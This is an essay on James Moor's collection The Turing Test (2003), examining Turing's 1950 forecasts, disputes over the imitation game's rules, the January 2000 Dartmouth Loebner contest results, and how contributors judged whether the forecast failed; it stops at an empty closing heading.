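# Moor's The Turing Test (2003) and its verdict on Turing's forecast for the year 2000

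## What Turing forecast in 1950 and how the book's authors read it

James H. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, edited *The Turing Test* (2003), a collection of fourteen chapters on the test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing forecast how well computers would do at this test by about 2000. Based partly on a contest that Dartmouth hosted in January 2000, Moor concluded that the forecast had failed. The strength of this verdict depends on exactly what Turing forecast and on the rules of the game he intended, which contributors to the book disputed.

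### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" and set it aside within a paragraph. He argued that trying to answer it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about what he called the imitation game.

The first version of the imitation game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. If X is the man and is asked how long his hair is, he may say it is shingled, with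 strands nine inches long. The woman can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, since the man can say the same. Ideally the players answer by teleprinter, a typewriter connected to another by wire, so that the interrogator can't hear their voices.

Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He wrote that this question replaces the original one about thinking. Its standard compares the interrogator's error rates with a man and with a machine in part A, and it contains no percentage.

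The typed exchange hides the players' looks and voices and lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, and a chess problem. The player is also asked to add 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. Such bluffing is allowed because player A's role is to deceive.

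Turing admitted that one could call the game unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might similarly do something that deserves to be called thinking but fail to pass for a person. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who has a chapter in Moor's book and introduced a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. So if no machine played well by 2000, that would count against Turing's timetable but leave open whether machines can think.

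At the end of his fifth section, Turing restated the question, now asking whether a suitable computer could play A satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". He did not explain why a man had replaced the woman. Most later writers have dropped gender altogether. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, for example, the two hidden players are a person and a machine, and the interrogator must say which is which.

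### The first forecast

Turing opened his sixth section with two forecasts. The first was that "in about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ play the imitation game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's 1950 forecast was for "about" fifty years later, so the year 2000 is approximate. He had an actual experiment in mind. Earlier in the paper he had imagined using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. Near the end he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment, which is what the organisers of a contest in 2000 set out to do.

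However, Turing forecast only that it would be *possible* to programme such computers, not that anyone would have done so. One program that plays well enough therefore proves the forecast true, but a poor showing by the programs actually written counts against it only to the extent that they represent the best that programmers of the day could do.

Turing measured a machine's storage capacity in binary digits, or bits, defining it as the logarithm to base two of the number of states the machine can be in. His figure of 10⁹ bits equals 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer on which he worked, which held about 165,000 bits. He based the figure on a rough comparison with the brain, whose capacity was estimated at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits. He inclined to the lower end, thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of that capacity,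 and said he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For scale, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* comes to about 2 × 10⁹ bits.

Turing expected the hard part to be the programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. The calculation supports his estimate, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The engineering half of the forecast turned out well. In *Turing Test*, a survey of the first fifty years of debate that Moor included in the book, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman observe that memory and speed beyond anything imaginable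 in 1950 had become reality by the turn of the century, while the forecast about the game remained a challenge. On a strict view, the storage figure is also part of Turing's forecast, so a program with a vastly larger store might play well enough and still show only that he had underestimated what the game requires.

Turing did not say who counts as an "average interrogator". The phrase suggests an ordinary person rather than someone practised at exposing programs, and the choice of judges can change the result considerably. He also did not say whether the five minutes cover both players together or each player separately. If they cover both, the machine is questioned for only about two and a half minutes, which makes its task easier.

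Readers most often misread the 70 per cent figure. An interrogator who is right in at most 70 per cent of games is wrong in at least 30 per cent, so the forecast requires a fooling rate (the share of judgements in which the machine is taken for the human) of at least 30 per cent. If nobody could distinguish the machine from a person, interrogators could only guess between X and Y, and the fooling rate would be 50 per cent. Turing forecast something well short of that. For example, an interrogator who identifies the machine with certainty in 40 games out of 100 and guesses blindly in the other 60 will be right in 40 + 30 = 70 games, which is enough to fulfil the forecast. Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, calls the threshold "quite low".

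Turing gave thirty per cent as an estimate of how far programmers would have got by about 2000, not as a pass mark. His standard for the game was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man, and he gave no figure for how often the man succeeds.

The Dartmouth's *Loebner competition to test computers*, the college newspaper's October 1999 announcement of the coming contest, made a different mistake and reversed Turing's number. It told readers that, according to Turing, an interrogator at the end of the century would have only a 30 per cent chance of correctly telling computer from human. That forecast would be extravagant, because the machine would have to seem more human than the human. Interrogators who are right 30 per cent of the time do worse than chance, and could raise their score to 70 per cent by reversing every answer. Moor told the same reporter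 that Turing's forecast for 2000 had interested him in the contest, and that he wanted to compare it with the reality.

Such a comparison takes many games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing did not specify the number of trials, and that decent evidence for a 70 per cent ceiling would need a reasonably large number. In ten games, a program with a true fooling rate of only 15 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of fooling three or more interrogators and so appearing to reach the threshold by luck. Fooling nobody is stronger evidence, since a program with a true rate of 30 per cent would do so in ten games only about 3 per cent of the time. Even with a hundred games, the standard error of a measured rate near 30 per cent is between four and five percentage points.

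### The second forecast and a remark on the radio

Turing's second forecast was about language and opinion. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

Rapaport finds two separate changes in this sentence and illustrates them with the verb "fly". People came to say that aeroplanes fly, perhaps at first as a metaphor that nobody now notices; in that case only the use of the word has changed. They also learned that the same physics holds up birds and planes, and that flapping wings are inessential, which changed what educated people believe about flight. "Computer" has a similar history. When Turing wrote about computation in 1936, the word mostly meant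 a person who computes, and today it almost never does. "Think" could likewise come to apply to machines through either kind of change.

Testing this forecast would require examining how people talk and what they are prepared to dispute, which no imitation game can do. A survey would be a sensible method here, though Turing had thought it absurd to settle the original question with one. The two forecasts are also independent. People might freely say that machines think even if the machines fail the game, or refuse to say so even if they play it well.

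Two years later Turing gave a much later date for what sounds like a harder test. He was speaking on BBC radio in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". That means 2052 at the earliest. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who recounts the discussion in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, therefore calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century.

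The remark fits the first forecast if that forecast is read as a modest one, that a machine would fool interrogators 30 per cent of the time after a short conversation. But Newman's phrase does not clearly distinguish the two, because the 1950 game already let the interrogator ask about nearly anything. Turing may have been thinking of longer questioning or a higher rate of success, or he may have grown more cautious. On any of these explanations, showing that the first forecast failed does not show that Turing was wrong about when a machine would pass the full test.

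### The dispute over the rules

On the standard reading, the machine must pass for a human being and the interrogator must tell human from machine. On the gender reading, the machine takes the man's part in a game of imitating a woman, and the experimenter compares its success with a man's. The disagreement matters here because "right identification" in the first forecast means something different on each reading.

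In *Turing's Rules for the Imitation Game*, a chapter of Moor's book, Piccinini (2003) argues that several independent lines of evidence support the standard reading and that the rival "literal" reading is very hard to fit into Turing's work. In the literal reading, the machine simulates a man who is imitating a woman, while the interrogator, unaware of the real purpose, tries to work out which player is the woman. Moor also supports the standard reading in his own chapter, though he grants that Turing proposed several variations of the game.

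Copeland thinks it rather unlikely that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman. He notes that Turing gave part B to a man in the later passage, which is odd if the machine's task is to pass for a woman. In a 1952 broadcast Turing said that the machine "has to try and pretend to be a man", and on another occasion he said the point of the test was to determine whether a computer can "imitate a brain", without mentioning sex.

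The forecast's position in Turing's paper also favours the standard reading. Turing introduced it as his belief about "the more accurate form of the question", just after referring back to the variant at the end of the previous section. In that variant B is a man, so the interrogator has no woman to identify. This evidence is not conclusive, because Turing never said that the players' aims had changed, but it bears on the forecast more directly than the game that opens the paper.

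On the standard reading of the forecast, average interrogators question a person and a machine for five minutes, knowing that one of the two is a machine, and then say which is the human. The forecast comes true if they are wrong in at least 30 per cent of a large number of games.

Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, which Moor also reprinted, argues that Turing's paper contains two tests, which he presented as equivalent but which can give different results for the same machine. She prefers the first, in which machine and man each try to pass for a woman, because it draws on resourcefulness and a critical attitude to one's own habitual responses. A man who plays A has to notice when his natural answer would give him away, suppress it and make up a better one. Success in this test is not measured by resemblance to ordinary human conversation, so Sterrett thinks many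 of the philosophical objections to the familiar test do not apply to it.

Copeland names Sterrett, together with Saul Traiger, among those who think Turing's criterion was the impersonation of a woman, which is not quite her position. She later complained in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* that she had expressly made no claim about which test Turing meant, and had also said that gender was not essential. Her substitute for gender impersonation is the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two impostors and one genuine contestant all claim to be the same person and a panel votes on which is real. In one episode, an impostor posing as a professional sponge diver had to name the most dangerous enemy he met under water. He said carelessness, and when the panellist pressed him for a living creature, he mentioned sharks and barracuda but added that nothing was really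 dangerous. Sterrett found this laughably desperate, yet the impostor, who knew little about sponge diving but could judge what the panel would accept, won three of the four votes.

In his chapter of Moor's book, Traiger goes further than Sterrett in his interpretation of the test. He rejects the usual understanding, that the computer must fool a person into thinking it is human, and favours a test based on the game that opens Turing's paper.

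On the gender reading, the machine would play against women, and the interrogators would try to pick out the woman. As Piccinini describes this reading, the interrogators must also not know that a machine is playing. This could change the result considerably, since people looking for a man will ask different questions from people looking for a computer. The first forecast would come true if the interrogators chose the machine as the woman in at least 30 per cent of five-minute games. Answering Turing's opening question requires a second series of games, with men in the machine's place. If the men fool interrogators in 40 per cent of their games, a machine that does so in 30 per cent fulfils the forecast but does worse than the men. If the men succeed in only 20 per cent, a machine that succeeds in 25 per cent does better than the men but misses the forecast. Judges in the contest of January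 2000 tried to tell programs from people, so the contest measured neither the machine's success rate in the gender game nor the men's.

Copeland rejects the gender reading but takes the man-and-woman game to be part of the scoring. The experimenter measures how often interrogators go wrong when a man imitates a woman, then checks whether they go wrong as often when a computer imitates a human. Assessing the first forecast requires only the second rate, which the standard reading supplies, but deciding whether a computer passes the test requires both. A weakness of the scheme is that the two impostors have different tasks, and there is no strong reason to expect passing for a woman and passing for a human to be equally difficult.

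Saygin and colleagues think the original design was meant to give the man and the machine equal tasks. Neither is a woman, so both have to pretend to be one, and the woman serves as a neutral point of comparison. On their account, the machine competes with the man's record and does not have to beat the woman. They suppose that the machine may still have to imitate a woman even in the later passage where a man plays B, but they admit that Turing's paper is ambiguous and that people now generally understand the test as one of passing for a human being. They add that Turing's own sample questions, about poetry, arithmetic and chess, are poorly suited to discovering somebody's sex.

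On either reading, Saygin and colleagues infer from the test's three-party design that Turing wanted the judge to have some comparison available. He could have had the judge talk to one hidden player and say what it was, but he chose a test in which the judge compares two players directly. Saygin and colleagues are sure that having a comparison affects the judge's decision, but they leave open whether it helps or hurts the machine. Rapaport observes that people now usually simplify the test to two parties, a judge and one hidden partner at a time.

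Simplifying the test to two parties changes what a fooling rate means. In a three-party test the judge must call exactly one player human, so random guessing gives a rate of 50 per cent, and Turing's 30 per cent can be measured against that baseline. In a two-party test the judge can call every partner human, or none. A poor program can therefore score far above 30 per cent with a trusting judge, while a good one can score near zero with a suspicious judge who also mistakes many people for machines. We can tell whether a two-party result meets Turing's forecast only if we know how often the same judges mistook people for machines.

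## The Dartmouth conference and contest of January 2000

On 28 and 29 January 2000, Dartmouth College held a conference called *The Future of the Turing Test: The Next Fifty Years*, which Moor coordinated. On the first day, the college also hosted that year's Loebner contest, an annual competition in which judges converse by text with hidden programs and people and try to tell which are which.

According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, a different institution ran the contest each year, with a new committee that had to start from scratch. Flinders University in South Australia hosted it in 1999. Moor took it on for 2000 because Turing's forecast was for that year, and Dartmouth's philosophers, computer scientists and linguists sponsored it jointly. The date also helped to advertise the contest, which the technology news site Slashdot discussed under the headline *Alan Turing's Prediction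 for the Year 2000*.

### The Loebner contest before 2000

Hugh Loebner, whose company made portable dance floors, had the idea for the Loebner Prize in 1988. He told The Dartmouth that he thought he could write a program that would pass the Turing test, but found no competition to enter it in. He offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program to pass, and a much smaller annual prize for the best entry. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991.

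The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee that day, described the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). A committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science, a fair approximation to Turing's "average interrogator". The committee believed no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so it limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Equipment failures left only two hidden people to play alongside six programs, and the organisers cut the conversations from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

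Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for a human, well above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. But Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so irrelevant replies looked like whimsy. When Shieber asked how he would have unmasked the program himself, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it word for word, or asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both. The result is weak evidence about Turing's forecast, because Turing's interrogator may ask anything.

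From 1995 judges could raise any subject. Weintraub won that year too, still relying on non sequiturs, and Saygin and colleagues describe several other tricks that programmers used. The 1997 winner, Converse, opened by asking about a story on the previous night's television news, then gave almost the same series of replies whatever the judge typed. Each judge saw only one conversation, so could not notice the repetition. Thom Whalen built a character called Joe, a janitor who worked nights, read no books or newspapers and watched no television, which gave him an excuse for knowing very little. But Joe kept giving the same few answers when he was stuck.

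Many of these programs descended from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Saygin and colleagues thought the contest programs were getting better, but called the earliest little more than slightly modified ELIZAs.

### The contest at Dartmouth

Six programs and four hidden people took part in the January 2000 contest. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* reported that the conversations lasted about fifteen minutes each. The judges then ranked all ten players from most to least human and rated them for "responsiveness" and "human quality". The organisers found that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, the period in Turing's forecast, and 93 per cent of the time after fifteen.

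The winning program was ALICE, by Richard Wallace of San Francisco. It worked by stimulus and response, comparing what the judge typed with a very long list of patterns and returning the reply Wallace had stored for the best match. It did not represent knowledge, reason, or remember earlier exchanges in the conversation. Wallace didn't regard this as a serious defect, and he told Salon that people mostly trade stock answers too.

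The judges' questions ranged from "How are you?" to "What is a lie?". One that worked particularly well was "What does the letter 'M' look like upside down?" A person pictures the letter and answers that it looks like a W. A program that just matches phrases can answer correctly only if its author foresaw that question or a similar one, and nobody can foresee every such question. Moor told The Dartmouth that the machines often missed the point of the judges' questions, and that programs gave coherent answers only in restricted and formal settings.

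The people didn't do perfectly either. Three of the four had at least one judge who took them for a computer.

### What the 91 per cent means

An accuracy of 91 per cent may not mean that the programs fooled the judges 9 per cent of the time. Only programs taken for people count towards Turing's 30 per cent. If the figure covers the judgements on all ten players, rather than only those on the six programs, some or all of the errors could be people taken for programs.

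Akman and Blackburn (2000), in *Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence*, quote the two percentages from the conference's own web page, along with the statement "No computer was mistaken for a human." If that is right, the judges made no errors about the programs, so 91 per cent cannot be their accuracy on programs alone. The most natural explanation is that the figure pools all ten players and that every error was a person taken for a machine, which also fits the newspaper's report about the three people.

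The table works out what the percentages imply if they do pool all ten players and every judge assessed every player.

| | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 91% | 93% |
| Average errors per judge, out of ten | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average fooling rate of the six programs, if every error was a program taken for a person | 15% | 12% |
| Share of judgements on the four people that were wrong, if every error was a person taken for a machine | 22.5% | 17.5% |

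The 15 per cent in the third row is half of what Turing forecast, but it is an average over six programs, and one good program would be enough to prove Turing right. If all the errors had involved a single program, that program would have fooled 90 per cent of the judges. In 1991, the judges took programs for people in 8 of 60 judgements, or 13 per cent, yet Weintraub's program fooled half the judges. The accuracy figure alone would therefore not have shown that the forecast had failed. The statement that no program fooled anyone is stronger evidence.

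The fourth row shows how often the same judges rejected real people. After five minutes, they did so in more than a fifth of their judgements, so they were fairly suspicious. But suspicion alone can't explain why they accepted people more than three-quarters of the time and never accepted a program.

Unlike Turing's interrogator, a judge at Dartmouth could call both a person and a program machines. A judge who did so might still have ranked the program above the person, which would have been a wrong identification in Turing's game. At the following year's contest, BBC News reported, one judge found ALICE more lifelike than one of the people. The Dartmouth rankings would show how often judges there ranked a program above a person, but neither the newspaper nor Akman and Blackburn give them.

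We can still set an upper limit on how often the judges would have picked ALICE as the human if it had been paired with each of the four people in turn. Suppose that each judge's ranking agreed with his or her verdicts, so that a program could rank above a person only if the judge had taken that person for a machine. After five minutes, the judges mistook people for machines 22.5 per cent of the time, so they would have picked ALICE at most that often. That is closer to Turing's 30 per cent than zero is, but still below it.

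Neither report gives the number of judges or how Moor's committee chose them, which are serious omissions. With ten players per judge, the panel must have had at least seven members to produce both 91 and 93 per cent after rounding. A panel of ten would fit exactly, with nine errors in a hundred judgements after five minutes and seven after fifteen. The panel's size matters because a program with a true fooling rate of 30 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of fooling none of seven judges, but only about a 3 per cent chance of fooling none of ten. The result is fairly good evidence against the programs that took part, but it comes from a small sample. If the judges were philosophers and computer scientists from the conference, they would also have been much more expert than Turing's average interrogator.

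### Judges, entrants and rules

Contest judges know that some players are machines, and they try to find them. Saygin and colleagues observe that once judges suspect a machine, they attack it until it gives itself away. In 1997 one judge asked every player, "When you got your first liscence, was it in a stick or an automatic?" The question never mentions cars or driving, and the misspelling was probably deliberate. Almost any American adult could answer it, but it's very hard to write a program that can.

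Judges who don't know that machines may be taking part can behave quite differently. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues tested PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype without knowing that any of them might be a program. When Colby's team later asked them to tell the program from the patients, they did no better than chance. This was partly because psychiatrists expect odd and irrelevant replies from paranoid patients, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of what judges know. Saygin and colleagues still believe that this knowledge can make a big difference, and they point out that Turing did not say exactly what the interrogator should be told.

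In *Passing Loebner's Turing Test*, a chapter of Moor's book, Sean Zdenek argues that the contest defined its conversations in two incompatible ways, as friendly, casual chats between strangers of equal power and as one-way transactions in which the judge controlled the conversation and tried to expose any player who wasn't human. People speak differently in these two situations. Zdenek also objects more broadly that the Turing test treats conversational skill as fixed, when speakers constantly adjust to how formal an occasion is, how well they know each other and who has more power.

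Zdenek thinks the conflict doesn't matter if the contest is only meant to ensure that nothing but a thinking, human player can pass. It does matter if the aim is to encourage programs that converse as well as people, because programmers then need to know which kind of conversation to prepare for. Whalen had prepared Joe to talk with a new acquaintance, with answers about his name, his home and the weather, but the judges often asked questions that nobody would ask someone they had just met.

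This objection has limited force for Turing's forecast. His game is explicitly an interrogation, and on the standard reading the interrogator's task is to find the machine, so a judge who asked about an upside-down M was playing by his rules. It is uncertain whether an average person, given five minutes and no practice, would think of such a question.

The leading laboratories did not compete, which is a bigger problem for judging a forecast about what was possible. Robby Garner, who won the two contests before Dartmouth, was a self-taught programmer and robot builder, according to Salon (2003). Dennett had resigned from the prize committee after Loebner rejected his proposals for new rules. He told Salon that a laboratory with a truly competent language program would be foolish to enter a contest that "somebody's cheezo hobby system" could win. Moor's explanation was milder. He said that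 many AI scientists worked on projects that had nothing to do with human conversation. Salon's writer suspected that researchers had promised to imitate human speech, found that they couldn't, and then dismissed the goal as mere mimicry.

The six programs may have understated what was possible in 2000 if Dennett and Moor were right, but were a fair sample of it if Salon's writer was. Dennett's superior laboratory program was hypothetical, though, and a program that could hold an ordinary conversation would have been famous even without a medal. Shieber had argued in the early 1990s that a prize works only when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond the technology of the day. His example was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a team won in 1977, eighteen years after its founding. He thought passing the Turing test was much too far off for such a prize to be appropriate.

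The rules also changed too often for results to be comparable from year to year. Under the 1999 rules, a program with a 50:50 chance of passing for a human being would win an intermediate prize of $25,000. Saygin and colleagues could not work out how the organisers would calculate this, and thought there were too few judges for such a statistic. The threshold was also well above Turing's, so a program could have fulfilled his forecast and still missed the prize. In 2001 the contest had two hidden people instead of the usual four, and Loebner was one of the judges. Moor said that the programs of 2000 had not improved dramatically on earlier ones, and he may well have been right, but comparing scores across years could not have established it.

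### How the book was made

Moor's collection appeared three years after the conference. It reprints journal articles and is not a volume of proceedings, although a review quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks traces its origin to the Dartmouth meeting. All fourteen chapters had first appeared in two journals between October 2000 and November 2001. Eleven came from *Minds and Machines*, with five from the November 2000 issue, five from February 2001 and one from November 2001. The other three came from the October 2000 issue of the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information*. Akman and Blackburn introduced that special issue, which marked the fiftieth anniversary of Turing's paper.

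Some of this work was older than the conference. Rapaport had submitted his paper in June 1999, and Saygin and colleagues had issued a version of their survey as a technical report that year. The book's list of origins gives only the journal issues, and Moor's preface mentions the contest but not the conference, so neither identifies the chapters presented at Dartmouth.

Moor arranged the chapters in five parts. "History" consists of Copeland's account of Turing's views and the survey by Saygin and colleagues. "Interpretation" contains the dispute over the rules between Sterrett, Traiger and Piccinini. "Criticism" contains Zdenek's chapter, another on the socialisation of talking machines, and one by Bruce Edmonds, who treats the test as one of social competence that a machine could acquire only through a long period of learning. "Defense" consists of chapters by Rapaport, Larry Hauser and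 Moor.

The last part, "Alternatives", offers replacements for the test. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci propose one based on creativity, and Gerald Erion proposes one named after Descartes. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, sets out a hierarchy of tests that places the usual typed test below one for robots, which must also match what people can do in the physical world.

In a short notice of the book for the journal *Computational Linguistics*, David Israel (2004) praised the overviews by Copeland and Moor but dismissed the part on the rules of the game as much ado about nothing. He also found "absolutely nothing of interest" in the book about dialogue or conversation, although Zdenek's chapter is almost entirely about those subjects.

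## How the contributors judged the forecast

Only three of the book's fourteen chapters judge Turing's first forecast: Moor's, Larry Hauser's, and the survey by Saygin and colleagues. All three conclude that it failed. Rapaport examines the wording of the second forecast but does not set out to judge either one. The other ten chapters, by Copeland, Sterrett, Traiger, Piccinini, Zdenek, Edmonds, Bringsjord and his co-authors, Erion, Harnad, and Edmund Ronald with Moshe Sipper, do not judge either forecast.

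### Moor's verdict

Moor counts one of Turing's predictions as disconfirmed, one as confirmed and another as still outstanding. The disconfirmed one is the first forecast. The confirmed one is almost certainly the second, that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, although Moor does not say so when he summarises his chapter. The outstanding one is harder to identify, but there are two candidates. One is Turing's undated hope, near the end of his 1950 paper, that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". By 2000, as Saygin and colleagues observed, chess programs sometimes beat world champions, but machines were a long way from competing in all such fields. The other is Turing's 1952 remark on the radio, which nobody could confirm before 2052.

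Moor rejects the first forecast because of the result of the Dartmouth contest and because AI had no serious competitor in prospect. He needs both reasons, because Turing forecast only what would be possible, and the failure of six programs doesn't show that a better one was impossible. If AI researchers had nothing better in their laboratories or in prospect, it is more likely that nobody could have met the forecast.

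The absence of a program that met Turing's forecast is stronger evidence that none was possible in 2000 if people were trying hard to build one. Someone might start by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that such a program was possible. If she believes that some team would have built one with 90 per cent probability had it been possible, its absence should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. If she puts that probability at only 25 per cent, because hardly anyone was working on the problem, her estimate should fall only to about 43 per cent. Moor's own remark that many AI scientists were working on other things therefore weakens his second reason.

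The state of the technology supports Moor better. Saygin and colleagues found that most conversation programs handled grammar poorly and had few tricks beyond changing pronouns, so that "I" became "you". Programs that learned from conversation did not yet seem very sophisticated. They thought the underlying problem was that researchers did not understand how people produce and understand language. If so, a large laboratory in 2000 would have had the same difficulty as a hobbyist.

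Others worded the result more cautiously. Akman and Blackburn paraphrase Turing's forecast as a claim about what would be feasible, and write only that the contest did not confirm it. In the publisher's description of Moor's book, the forecast "remains unfulfilled", which means it could still come true late. This wording was safer in early 2000 because Turing had said "about" fifty years.

Moor also made his own forecast, telling The Dartmouth that it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after a five-minute conversation. Weintraub's program had already fooled half the judges in 1991, so Moor presumably meant a conversation on any subject. Even so, he predicted much worse performance than he needed to contradict Turing, because fooling someone is much easier than fooling 30 per cent of interrogators.

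### Hauser's two conclusions

Hauser, in *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), calls the failure of the first forecast "abject". He concludes that the imitation game is an apt test of human-level intelligence, and in particular not too easy. He also concludes that we should not expect human-level AI soon.

The contest gives some support to the claim about the test. ALICE worked by matching phrases, and if it had passed, people would naturally have blamed the test. But its failure shows only that the test was not too easy for the programs of 2000. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection. He imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and argued that it would pass without being intelligent. Nobody could build this machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the failure of real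 programs doesn't show whether Block was right.

Saygin and colleagues answer the same worry by asking anyone who finds the test too easy to describe a machine that people could build, and to prove that it would pass without deserving to be called intelligent. If a simple bag of tricks did pass, they would accept either that the test is too easy or that the human mind is a bag of tricks too. They write that after fifty years there were only rudimentary chatbots and thought experiments. This seems a fair reply to people who expect simple tricks to succeed, but it doesn't refute Block, whose argument never depended on anyone building the machine.

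Hauser's other conclusion, about the timing of human-level AI, is weaker. A poor result in 2000 indicates how far programs had got, but a forecast also requires some idea of how fast they will improve. Fifty years of slow progress is evidence about the next few years only if the methods stay much the same.

Trusting the test because unintelligent programs fail it also risks arguing in a circle. We must already know that the programs are unintelligent, so we learn little new from their failure. We knew this about ALICE because Wallace had explained how it worked.

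### Whether ordinary speech shows that machines think

Hauser is much more optimistic about the second forecast. He thinks that people now commonly acknowledge computer thought processes in practice, and that this "amply confirms" that computers already think in some manner and have some intelligence. He also takes it as growing support for the hypothesis that they will eventually think at a human level.

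Turing had rejected using a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, and Harnad, in LSE's *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, agrees that such a survey would be a waste of time. Turing's second forecast, that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, could come true even if those people were wrong.

Rapaport's distinction between the use of words and educated opinion makes the difficulty clearer because it splits the second forecast in two. The forecast about words could come true even if everyone still believed what people believed in 1950. Someone who says that a chess program is thinking about its next move may mean only that it hasn't moved yet. The forecast about opinion requires educated people to stop regarding being human as essential to thinking.

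Rapaport's example of flight shows why we can't tell from the absence of contradiction which change has occurred. On his account, aeroplanes really do fly as birds do, but spaceships and missiles arguably "fly" only in an extended sense, and some missiles might be better described as "falling". Yet people can say that any of these things flies without expecting an argument. If the same is true of "think", then the fact that people say without objection that computers think doesn't show whether computers really think or do so only in an extended sense.

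However, Rapaport also supplies the best defence of Hauser, which is that the two changes can go together, and that a real similarity may be why a word spreads so easily. The earliest use of "computer" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from 1646, refers to people, and the earliest for a machine dates from 1897. In 1950 Turing still usually wrote "digital computer" or "electronic computer", as if some readers might otherwise picture a person. The word later spread to mainframes, laptops and the chips in cars because all of them compute. If people had noticed machines doing what people do when they think, and had therefore begun to say that machines think, their usage would be some evidence for Hauser's view. But the evidence would then be the similarity itself, which we can examine without asking how people talk.

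It is also doubtful that educated opinion had changed enough by 2000 to fulfil the second half of the forecast. Much of Rapaport's chapter is a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside thought he spoke Chinese, although he understood none of it. Philosophers were still debating this argument when Moor assembled the book. Some years later, *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis denied that any computer had come near real thinking. Anyone who told philosophers in 2000 that machines think should have expected contradiction, so the second half of the forecast was probably right about the use of words but wrong, or at least premature, about educated opinion.

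### "Too much, too early"

Saygin and colleagues also concede that the first forecast failed. The contest transcripts they quote come from 1995 to 1997, so they based their verdict on the general record of conversation programs, not on the result at Dartmouth. They explain that many critics of the test expected "too much, too early". They argue that treating the test as the ultimate goal of AI makes many remarkable achievements look weak.

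They compare the problem to Fermat's last theorem. Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a proof but no room for it, and mathematicians then failed to find one for more than 300 years. Andrew Wiles finally proved the theorem using mathematics developed long after Fermat's death. Similarly, they suggest, nobody in 2000 had the theory that a successful program would require.

The comparison with Fermat's theorem supports Turing's broader idea more than his forecast. Fifty years of poor chatbots don't show that no machine can pass the test, just as centuries of failed proofs didn't show that the theorem was false. Saygin and colleagues accept that passing may be impossible, but they find that no argument so far establishes this. Turing's forecast, though, had a date that he set himself. Few people now believe that Fermat had a proof, so if the comparison holds, Turing was wrong about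 how close success was.

They also listed some methods programmers might try, such as programs that learn, and statistical techniques for representing sequences of words and the probabilities that words occur near one another. The statistical approach would not obviously require a theory of how people use language, so it does not quite fit the comparison to Fermat. They expected success, if it came at all, to follow from an accumulation of other achievements, and they declined to estimate when. They predicted only that in about fifty years someone would be writing a paper called "Turing Test: 100 Years Later".

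### Moor's defence of the test

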